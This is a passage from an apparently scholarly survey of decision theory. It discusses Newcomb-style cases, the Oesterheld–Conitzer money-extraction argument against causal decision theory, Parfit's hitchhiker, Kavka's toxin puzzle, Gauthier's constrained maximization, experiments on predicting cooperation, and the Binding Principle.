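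A follower of EDT can therefore foresee that, if she looks, she will pay $3,000 for a box she could have had free, and lose $2,000 on average. She would rather pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined the box's contents before the predictor made any forecast, so neither agent had better opportunities. Wells concludes by saying "goodbye to evidential decision theory".

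Ahmed and Price's answer is less effective against this case, because Wells judges both agents from the same point of view, before either sees the light. A defender of EDT can say that the agent who follows EDT loses only because it can't commit itself to taking the box for free. Wells replies that agents who follow CDT can't commit themselves either, and they still don't lose.

Other causal theorists draw different lessons about winnings. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops a new causal theory on which the mark of rational choice is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than the wealth it ends up with. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales defends Lewis's view that the argument from winnings does not settle the dispute.

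### Testing theories by their success

Greene thinks winnings do matter, and proposes treating thought experiments in decision theory like drug trials. An experimenter varies one thing, holds other influences fixed, and observes the result. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies.

If she varies only the act, she has to hold the contents of the boxes fixed, because the act doesn't affect them. Everyone who takes both boxes then gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. If she instead varies the agent's decision theory, she has to start before the forecast, while the theory can still affect the prediction. Agents whose theory recommends taking one box then tend to get the million. The same holds in the transparent version. Because both experiments measure causes and effects, Greene holds that even someone who thinks causally can favour taking one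 box.

Greene prefers to vary the decision theory and compare two agents with equal ability, luck and accuracy of belief. He argues that it would be odd if being more rational still made one of them do worse.

Greene doesn't apply the method to cases that punish an agent simply for using a particular theory, such as one in which a demon kills followers of CDT. Counting such a case against CDT would be like judging a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisoned every patient who received it. Newcomb's problem is allowed, because the predictor responds to the expected choice, whatever theory produces it. Greene also excludes forecasts made before the agent was born. The agent's theory can't have influenced those, so he takes such an experiment to test whatever produced the agent.

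Greene's method also avoids recommending acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. In a well-known case, a bodily condition makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Giving people a theory that recommends against smoking would deprive them of a pleasure without preventing any cancer, so Greene's method recommends smoking.

Greene's experiment treats unequal opportunities differently from Wells's. It varies the theory, so the better chance of finding a million is one of the theory's effects, and the experimenter has no reason to correct for it. A causal theorist can accept this result and still deny that an act must be rational because the most successful theory recommends it. Greene's test assumes that it must be, so it will not persuade someone who evaluates the act separately from the theory.

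### A seller who predicts the buyer

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT still win money, but less than they could have. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which followers of CDT make a choice that loses them money to someone else on average, when they could have kept it.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer knows all this and can't randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

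| Seller's forecast | Box 1 contains | Box 2 contains |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so under EDT a purchase has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under EDT, he should therefore buy nothing.

Under CDT, he uses his probabilities for the forecasts without conditioning on his choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she expects him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expects him to buy neither. Then

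P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing the $3. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so under CDT he should buy it. On average he loses 25 cents to the seller. He agrees with her valuation as soon as he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose and can infer that it is probably empty.

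The causal theorist's usual defence is weaker here. A two-boxer always gets the most he can from the boxes in front of him, even when that is only $1,000. Three times in four, this buyer pays for the empty box while the other one holds $3, so he can't blame a lack of opportunity. The causal theorist can fairly reply that someone who refuses to buy always misses a profitable purchase too, since at least one box contains $3 whatever the forecast, but that person keeps his money.

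### Paying not to receive the offer

The buyer in this case loses only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about what counts as an expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case to a Dutch book, a set of offers that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee it a loss.

The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't forecast whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

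| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuses on Monday and buys nothing on Tuesday | $0 for certain |
| Refuses on Monday and buys a box on Tuesday | Loses $1 or gains $2, with an average loss of $0.25 |
| Pays on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain |

On Monday, a follower of CDT treats his choice on Tuesday like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25 if he refuses to pay, and he pays the $0.20. He loses that amount whatever the boxes contain, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. He would also pay if he used EDT on Monday but knew that he would use CDT on Tuesday, so the loss comes from how he will choose on Tuesday.

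The follower of EDT in Wells's case makes the same kind of payment, spending $2,000 to stop herself from acting on EDT after she sees the light. She would have done better to look at the light and take the box without paying. So either theory can lead an agent to pay to stop herself from following it later.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think CDT's version is harder to excuse. Defenders of either theory can often explain a change of mind by something that happened in between. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast ends the agent's causal influence over the opaque box. In the transparent version, seeing the million means the agent's choice no longer gives evidence about it. The light might similarly explain the change in Wells's case. But nothing happens to the boxes between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer learns nothing about them, so his valuation changes only because a future choice has become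 a present one.

### How a causal theorist can reply

The seller needs very little accuracy to make money this way, though a causal theorist might deny that anyone could predict a follower of CDT even that well. Suppose she is right 55% of the time about which box the buyer will choose, and puts $2.10 in each box she expects him to leave. According to CDT, at least one box is worth at least 5 cents more than its price, but the buyer loses an average of 5.5 cents per purchase. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

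The buyer could escape by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never ranks tossing a coin above buying the box he expects more from, and it permits tossing only when the two boxes seem equally good to him. If the seller can see him toss a coin and empties both boxes when he does, CDT advises against tossing.

Someone might also object that such cases are irrelevant, and that using them to judge CDT is like testing a car underwater. A causal theorist would find it awkward to say this, because the seller's offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which philosophers use to explain what is distinctive about CDT.

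Another reply is to amend CDT. Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that CDT still favours it once the agent believes it will make it. This requirement gives the buyer no guidance here unless he can use a coin to decide. If he believes he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he believes he will buy neither, both boxes look full, so buying one looks better. A different amendment would have him follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. That would prevent the sure loss, but he would still buy a box in the original case, which has no earlier decision.

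Oesterheld and Conitzer think it more promising to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every set. They conclude that orthodox CDT needs a substantial change of this sort, if not the abandonment of two-boxing.

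Some two-boxers had already rejected orthodox CDT because of a similar case. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an agent who may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B, that together contain $100. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put the $100 in B if he expects it to take A, and in A if he expects it to take B. If he expects it to take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box. The expected values that CDT assigns to the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet an agent who takes a box will almost always find it empty.

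Spencer and Wells hold that the agent should take the envelope. They also reject the usual argument for two-boxing, which is that it is never rational to choose an act when another would do better in every state the agent can't influence. They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because they think rational choice depends on what would actually yield the most and on whether the agent can be guided by it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The frustrated agent and the seller's customer have no such knowledge about their closed boxes, so a two-boxer who reasons this way has grounds for keeping his dollar.

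## From 1983: agents whose dispositions others can read

The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case uses her forecast to take money from an agent who follows CDT. A predictor who means no harm can also leave such an agent badly off by turning down a deal that would have benefited them both. In the 1980s several philosophers studied deals in which one person must act first, judging from the other's face or manner whether he will keep his side of the deal.

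### The driver in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He can't pay her now, so he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. Parfit is transparent in this example, meaning that others can read his dispositions with certainty. If he lies, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

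Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. In later versions, the driver is an expert at reading faces and rescues only people she expects to pay. If the rescue is worth $1 million to the hitchhiker and the reward is $1,000, the case has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and a disposition to pay is worth having if her accuracy exceeds about 0.50025. But once he reaches home, he is safe whether or not he pays, so CDT and EDT both recommend that he keep his money. Updateless decision theory, which came later, recommends that he pay.

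The hitchhiker would like to make a sincere promise in the desert and then break it once he is home. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) explains why nobody can plan to do this, using a story about two farmers adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested the two fields together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he need not worry about his reputation, and he is indifferent to his neighbour's welfare. Once she has helped him, helping her will take work and bring him nothing. She knows this, so she does not help him, and both end up worse off.

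A sincere assurance would have persuaded her, because she is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar. But to give one, he must intend to help her and believe that he will. He could give a sincere assurance now and break it later, but he can't plan to do both. If he thinks that his best reasons will favour staying at home when her crops are ready, and that he acts on his best reasons, he must expect to stay at home. He can't avoid this by saying that the force of his reasons may change by then, because he can foresee the change.

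Someone might reply that the farmer does as well as a rational person can, and that people with warmer feelings or a talent for deceit will do better. Gauthier thinks this treats rationality as a handicap, like a weak back. A rational person can perform the same acts as anyone else, and rationality is supposed to guide the choice among them. If the farmer's reasons all come from the aim of making his life go well, it is troubling that acting on them successfully makes his life go worse. A causal theorist can answer, much as Gibbard and Harper answered the one-boxers, that the neighbour rewards people she expects to act irrationally, and the farmer isn't one of them.

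### A reward for an intention

A year before Parfit's book appeared, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a person is rewarded for intending to do something, whether or not they later do it. In his toxin puzzle, as Gauthier retells it, a wealthy scholar will put $1 million in a person's bank account at midnight if he believes then that the person sincerely intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The scholar is known for judging intentions well, so pretending is unlikely to work.

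The driver in the desert cares about the hitchhiker's intention only as a sign that he will pay her, whereas the scholar doesn't care whether anyone drinks the toxin. Kavka thought a rational person still couldn't form the intention at midnight, collect the money and pour the toxin away, easy as that may seem. The person can foresee at midnight that by morning there will be nothing to gain by drinking. A million dollars is an excellent reason to have the intention, but people intend to do things because they see reasons to do them, and here there is no reason to drink.

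The puzzle also removes a moral complication. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay has broken a promise to someone who saved his life, so readers may feel that he should pay because he owes it to her. The scholar loses nothing if no one drinks, so anyone who thinks it rational to drink must have some other reason.

Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink. Suppose that just before midnight someone could strap the person to a couch, with a tube that pours the toxin into his mouth at eight. If this would convince the scholar, and nothing less unpleasant would, the million would be worth a bad night as well as a day's illness. Gauthier argues that simply deciding to drink is a better way to get the million, since it spares the person the night on the couch. His opponent agrees that deciding to drink would be better if one could do it, but still denies that drinking is rational. Gauthier replies that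 it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

They disagree about whether a person who would have gained by binding himself should act as though he had done so. CDT recommends the couch if he can arrange it in time to affect the scholar's belief, but it does not recommend drinking when he is free to refuse.

### Constrained maximizers

Gauthier had built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Its central case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version below, each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the other player's second.

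| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| Agent defects | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

Whatever the other player does, the agent gets $1 more by defecting. The same is true of the other player, so two players who reason this way get $1 each, although they could have had $2 each.

Gauthier's "straightforward maximizer" always makes the choice that is best for himself at the time. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with those she recognises as like herself, provided she can expect to do better than if everyone went their own way, and defects against everyone else. She isn't just waiting for a better opportunity to cheat. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes Gauthier's insistence that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

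Gauthier first considers transparent players. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020) describes him as comparing two arguments about which disposition is better for them. According to the first, a straightforward maximizer gets $3 instead of $2 from anyone who is going to cooperate, and does no worse with anyone else. According to the second, which Gauthier accepts, others will cooperate only with a constrained maximizer, who therefore gets $2 where a straightforward maximizer gets $1. The first argument holds the other player's choice fixed. A causal theorist does this when evaluating an act, but it is a mistake when evaluating a disposition that the other player can see, because the disposition affects his choice.

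Real people are at best translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. A constrained maximizer will then sometimes fail to recognise another, and will sometimes cooperate with a straightforward maximizer who takes advantage of her. Gauthier derived a condition for when her disposition still pays. It depends on three numbers:

- s, the share of constrained maximizers in the population;
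- g, the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate;
- e, the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one will exploit her, because he recognises her and she doesn't recognise him.

In every other meeting both players defect and get $1. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability s, and with probability g they gain an extra $1 each. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − s, and with probability e she loses the $1 she would otherwise have had. A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting constrained ones, which gives him an extra $2. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

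Constrained: 1 + sg − (1 − s)e

Straightforward: 1 + 2se

The constrained maximizer does better when sg > (1 + s)e, or

g / e > 1 + 1/s

With other payoffs, let G be what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting, X what a player gains by exploiting someone, and L what the victim loses, all measured from the payoff when both defect. The condition is then

g / e > X/G + (1 − s)L / (sG)

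Suppose constrained maximizers recognise each other 80% of the time and fall victim to straightforward ones 20% of the time, so g/e is 4. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers average $1.30 and straightforward ones $1.20. If only a quarter is constrained, the averages are $1.05 and $1.10, so straightforward maximizers do better. The two dispositions do equally well when a third of the population is constrained.

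| Share of constrained maximizers | g/e must exceed | Highest tolerable chance of exploitation if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 2 | 40% |
| 50% | 3 | 27% |
| 25% | 5 | 16% |
| 10% | 11 | 7% |

When nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, the condition is the same as the readability condition for an agent who bears the cost only if the other party trusts it. The other player's cooperation is worth $2 and cooperating costs $1, so g must be more than twice e. When constrained maximizers are rarer, they must recognise one another more reliably, because they have fewer chances to gain from cooperation and more chances to lose from misplaced trust.

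The calculation is for a newcomer choosing a disposition in a population whose members already have settled ones. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case for constrained maximization works only for an actor entering such a population, where the others are rule-followers rather than rational actors. Franssen finds that two rational actors who confront each other and must both choose a disposition will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. The inequality shows the same difficulty on a larger scale, since no finite value of g/e is high enough when s is zero. Gauthier's argument can show why an agent gains by joining an existing practice of cooperation, but it explains much less well how the practice began.

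### When the same reasoning recommends changing back

Even when an agent benefits from being a constrained maximizer, it doesn't follow that cooperating is rational. At the time of choosing, the agent would still get $1 more by defecting. Gauthier linked the disposition to the act by holding that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that this principle undermines itself. Before the other player has chosen, the agent does best to have a cooperative disposition, because the other player will see it and cooperate. Once he has chosen, that disposition can only cost her $1, so the best disposition to adopt is now the straightforward one. If it is rational to act on the disposition that is best to adopt, she should switch to the straightforward one and defect. The other player can foresee this, so he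 has no reason to trust her.

The agent might avoid the problem by making her disposition irrevocable. Others could then rely on it, but MacIntosh thinks it would no longer show that cooperating is rational. It would be like a compulsion she had arranged for herself, and would *cause* her to cooperate without giving her any reason to. In the earlier paper he says that she has rationally configured herself to behave irrationally. A follower of CDT can accept this description, since CDT implies the same about someone who binds herself to take one box.

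MacIntosh reports that Gauthier replied to him in correspondence that if an agent's commitments would lapse as soon as they had served their purpose, others would know she would not keep them, so her way of deliberating would not be the most advantageous. MacIntosh agreed, but he did not think Gauthier had described a way of deliberating that would *not* lapse. As long as the agent judges her dispositions by their future benefits to her, she will judge them differently once the other player has acted.

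### The man who would not give up a coconut

Parfit objected that Gauthier's principle also justifies acts that nobody would call rational. He made this objection in *Reasons and Persons* and developed it in a paper finished in 1994 and published in 2001. In the paper's example, two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats whatever happens to him as a result. He has a bomb that would kill them both, and he hopes to make the other man his slave by repeatedly threatening to explode it. The second man can keep his freedom only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats. This is a reasonable precaution, because the threat-fulfiller will be able to see that threats are now useless. But one day, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he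 gets a coconut.

The threat-ignorer had good reason to acquire his disposition. If that makes acting on it rational, he should keep the coconut even though he knows he will die as a result. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*.

As in the hitchhiker's case, the agent in this example acquires a disposition for its effect on someone who can read it. But the hitchhiker's disposition works, and he has to pay only because the driver has saved him, whereas the threat-ignorer's disposition has failed and acting on it gains him nothing. Gauthier made this difference part of his theory in his 1994 paper.

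### Assurances that succeed and threats that fail

Gauthier still held that one should judge a way of deliberating by its overall effect on how one's life goes, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. But he added a test for the agent to apply when the time comes to act. She compares how her life will go if she honours her commitment with how it would have gone if she had never made it. If she is at least as well off honouring it, she should do so, even if she could now do better by breaking it. If she is worse off, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best from now on.

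The hitchhiker who pays passes this test, because he would rather be at home without the reward money than in the desert with it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help also passes. The test also requires people to keep poor bargains. Someone who has promised $100 for an object the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay if the object is worth at least $100 to him. Nobody would sell to him if he kept only the promises he still thought were the best he could have made.

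Threats usually fail the test. Gauthier describes two farmers who have always shared the cost of maintaining the stretch of lane they both use. The farmer further from the road now proposes to stop contributing, because his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If he stops contributing despite the threat and she carries it out, she will have no usable lane, whereas without the threat she would have had a lane that she maintained alone. She would be worse off than if she had never made the threat, so carrying it out would be irrational. Because she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make it.

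Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if adopting a policy of retaliation was rational, so was retaliating. He now thought this argument ignored what the agent learns when deterrence fails. She made the threat because she believed it was her best course, and she has learned that it wasn't. By contrast, the farmer whose neighbour helps him has learned only that his assurance worked as he hoped.

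Gauthier shows with an example that the test rules out some valuable assurances as well as threats. If a farmer's neighbour doesn't help him, his payoff is 5. If she helps and he helps her in return, his payoff is 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, depending on luck. Assuring her of his help has an expected payoff of 6.4, so it looks worthwhile in advance. But if he is unlucky, returning her help leaves him with 0 instead of 5. By Gauthier's test, he should then refuse, so the most he can sincerely promise is to help if his luck is good.

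The neighbour gets 9 if she doesn't help him. If she does, she gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so his conditional promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. She declines, and he gets 5. His optimal policy ex ante is to help her whatever his luck, but Gauthier's test rules this out.

To recover part of the loss, Gauthier allowed an agent to apply the test to a general policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating when its competitors cut their prices. Even if retaliating on one occasion costs more than it gains, the firm may still be better off than it would have been without the policy, in which case retaliating is rational. The same reasoning could support a policy of giving assurances that sometimes turn out badly. But it can't support what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying out such a threat after it failed would be a disaster for the agent that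 no past benefit of the policy could make up for.

Gauthier so came to think that an agent should sometimes act as if committed, but should also take account of what she has learned since. He acknowledged that this prevents her from making some commitments that would have been worthwhile in advance. He didn't think any theory could avoid the problem entirely, because the course that looks best before the agent knows how things will turn out may not look best afterwards.

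### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Gauthier also revised his view of dispositions, now holding that it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. In the original story, the threat-ignorer loses that belief when he hears the fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit replies by changing the story. Suppose the threat-ignorer would have died some time ago without his disposition, so acquiring it has made his life go better overall, even if it kills him today. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier's revised principle still implies that it is rational to refuse.

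Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is making one's life go better. The threat-ignorer could then give up the coconut. But Parfit points out that this principle would also fail to justify keeping some promises. A reputation for keeping promises is useful when people are making agreements, but once an agent can break a promise quickly and in secret, it would be better for him to lose his trustworthiness for just long enough to do so. Gauthier needs a principle on which past benefits justify keeping a promise but not dying for a coconut, and Parfit thinks he hasn't found one.

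In Parfit's other main example, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The robber may kill them all anyway to avoid being caught. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it and knows what it does, realises that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Since these acts come from a disposition it is in his interest to have, they are rational on Gauthier's view. Gauthier had replied that the crazy acts were useful because they helped to convince the robber. In Parfit's version, the robber is already convinced and the acts have only bad effects.

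Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He also rejects the argument that Gauthier's theory must be right because people do better if they believe it. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and conceded that they would still be false. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Believing this would be useful, but nobody would take its usefulness as evidence that it was true.

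These examples work well against the principle that *any* act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition, but less well against paying the driver. The man could have convinced the robber without burning anything, and the burning is, as Parfit says of such acts in general, an unwelcome side effect. The driver looks in the hitchhiker's face for a disposition to pay, and the hitchhiker can't have that disposition while expecting to keep the money. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can therefore say that an act is rational if the agent benefited because someone else foresaw that act. Parfit would reply that the benefit came from the disposition, which the driver saw, and that the payment itself has no good effects. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, where one side judges an act by what it causes and the other by the policy it belongs to.

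The narrower principle also settles the coconut case. The threat-ignorer gains nothing this time from anyone foreseeing his refusal, so the principle gives him no reason to refuse. But someone who defends following the policy that was best in advance can't adopt the principle so easily, because that policy may have included refusing every threat.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh proposes that the agent should change her preferences instead of acting against them. Before the other player looks at her, she makes herself want to cooperate with people like herself. The other player sees this and cooperates. When her turn comes, she most prefers to cooperate, so she is maximizing as usual. MacIntosh says this makes Gauthier's talk of constraint unnecessary.

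Even an agent who comes to like mutual cooperation best may have no reason to cooperate. Suppose she values it at 40, exploiting the other player at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If she thinks the other player is as likely to cooperate as not, the expected value of cooperating is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and that of defecting is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. She has no reason to cooperate unless she expects him to, and if he has the same preferences, he is in the same position.

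MacIntosh therefore makes the new preferences depend on what the other player is like. The agent's first preference is to defect against anyone who will probably defect, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. Her second is mutual cooperation, and her third is to cooperate with people who share her first two preferences. Her fourth is to exploit such people, and her last is to be exploited. When two such agents meet, neither can satisfy the first preference. Cooperating satisfies the third and will probably satisfy the second, while defecting can satisfy only the fourth, so both cooperate.

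This also keeps the agent from changing back. A disposition adopted to serve her old preferences would no longer serve them once the other player had chosen. But if her preferences themselves have changed, she judges any further change by the new ones, which give her no reason to stop wanting to cooperate.

People may not be able to do this. Parfit notes that it is hard to acquire a belief merely because it would be useful, and the same seems true of a preference. Many philosophers would also regard such a change as bad faith. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that regarding it as bad faith leads to contradictions, and that the proposal justifies sincere threats as well as assurances. A leader who wants above all to prevent harm could come to want retaliation for its own sake, if that made an attack less likely. If the attack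 came anyway, she would retaliate and add to the harm, which would be rational given her new preferences.

CDT can endorse MacIntosh's proposal without amendment, because changing one's preferences before anyone looks is a way of binding oneself that has good causal effects. The proposal therefore helps a hitchhiker who can change his preferences before the driver reads his face. But a hitchhiker who has reached home with his old preferences still has no reason to pay by CDT's standards.

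### How well people read each other

All these arguments assume that people can't easily hide what they are like. Parfit had objected early on that it would be best to seem trustworthy but break promises whenever that was advantageous. Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent for this. According to Parfit, Gauthier later stopped claiming that people couldn't deceive others, and argued that being trustworthy would still benefit them. Parfit thinks Gauthier needed the original claim, because someone who can get away with insincerity gains nothing from being sincere.

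In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how readable people are. They brought strangers together in groups of three to talk for up to half an hour. The subjects knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, with the payoffs in the table above, and they were free to make promises. Each subject then chose in private and predicted what each of the others had chosen.

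Subjects cooperated in about 74% of their choices. When they predicted that a partner would cooperate, they were right 81% of the time, compared with about 74% for random guessing. When they predicted that a partner would defect, they were right 57% of the time, compared with about 26% for random guessing. They were therefore much better than chance at identifying defectors, though still often wrong.

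The readability condition compares how often subjects expected cooperation from people who cooperated and from people who defected. The published percentages imply rates of about 89% and 60%, so p − q is about 0.29. In this game the partner's cooperation is worth $2 and cooperating costs $1, so cooperation pays only if the difference is at least 0.5. If every partner had cooperated with exactly the people he expected to cooperate, cooperators would have averaged about $1.78 and defectors about $2.20.

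So these subjects were translucent, but not enough to make cooperation profitable in the game they played. At the same level of readability, cooperation would be profitable if the partner's trust were worth more than about three and a half times what the agent gave up by keeping faith. Many favours meet that standard, and a rescue from the desert far exceeds it.

The result may also overstate how well people read settled dispositions. After half an hour's talk, some of the groups had presumably come to like one another and agreed to cooperate, so a subject could predict a partner's choice from how the conversation had gone. Such a prediction would still help in deciding whether to rely on the partner, but it would be weaker evidence of what he was like when he arrived.

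Later results depend a good deal on whether people know about the game beforehand. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline had students talk in threes without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and the students then predicted one another's choices no better than chance. Jason Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay went back to announcing the game in advance for *We Can See Inside* (2016). They ran three new studies and reanalysed the data from all the replications they knew of. The combined results supported the original finding that people can predict each other's choices better than chance.

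The stakes in these laboratory games were a few dollars. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven used a television show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for much larger prizes, and asked experimental subjects to estimate how likely each contestant was to cooperate. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012) reports that these estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. If other players responded to contestants in proportion to estimates like these, being trusted would have to be worth about 14 times what a contestant gives up by cooperating for a cooperative disposition to benefit them. The subjects were watching strangers on a screen and couldn't question them, whereas a driver deciding whether to rescue someone could ask questions first. The subjects correctly expected more cooperation from contestants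 who volunteered a promise to cooperate.

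## From 2004: binding oneself, and causal theories that act as if bound

If the hitchhiker could sign an enforceable contract in the desert, he would get his ride whether he followed CDT or EDT. A defender of either theory can therefore blame the hitchhiker's trouble on the lack of a contract. Arntzenius and the philosophers Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave this kind of defence in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004).

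### Satan's apple

In one of their cases, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, finishing in two minutes. The value of each piece to her equals its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, a loss of 10.

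A single piece never determines whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting the first gains her 1/2 and has no effect on whether she stays. If she regards her choices as independent of one another, she should accept it under both CDT and EDT. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, and she can foresee all this before the first offer.

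Now suppose Satan also lets her bind herself. She can commit to taking the first hundred pieces and no more, which gives her nearly the whole apple and keeps her in Eden. (A hundred and one would be slightly better, and so on without end, so the theory has to let her settle for a plan that is good enough.)

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the theory is not at fault, and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham calls the claim behind this conclusion the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. All three confirmed to Meacham that this was their position.

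Binding here means having an extra option, such as giving irrevocable instructions to a lawyer. Meacham points out that willpower would not help, because a strong-willed Eve who stops at a hundred pieces when her theory tells her to take another is no longer following it.

### What the principle does to the argument from winnings

Meacham shows that the Binding Principle, though it looks neutral between CDT and EDT, favours EDT in the argument from winnings. Causal theorists had answered that argument with cases in which followers of EDT also end up poor. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to one box before looking. In the baseball case, she would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictor's announcement. She does badly in both cases only if she can't bind herself, so under the principle her losses don't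 count against EDT. Her loss in Wells's case of the cheque and the bill wouldn't count either, because she would commit, before seeing the light, to taking the box for free.

CDT can't be excused this way if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Nothing the agent does can affect the forecast, so CDT never recommends binding oneself to one box. Even a follower of CDT who can bind herself takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. So anyone who accepts the Binding Principle must give up the causal theorist's counterexamples, but the original complaint against CDT remains.

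Meacham considers whether a similar case would trouble EDT. A follower of EDT who starts life knowing what the boxes contain will take both, and will get only $1,000 if the opaque box is empty. Meacham replies that this agent never expects one-boxing to make her rich, whereas the argument from winnings is about agents who can see in advance that people who choose differently will do better.

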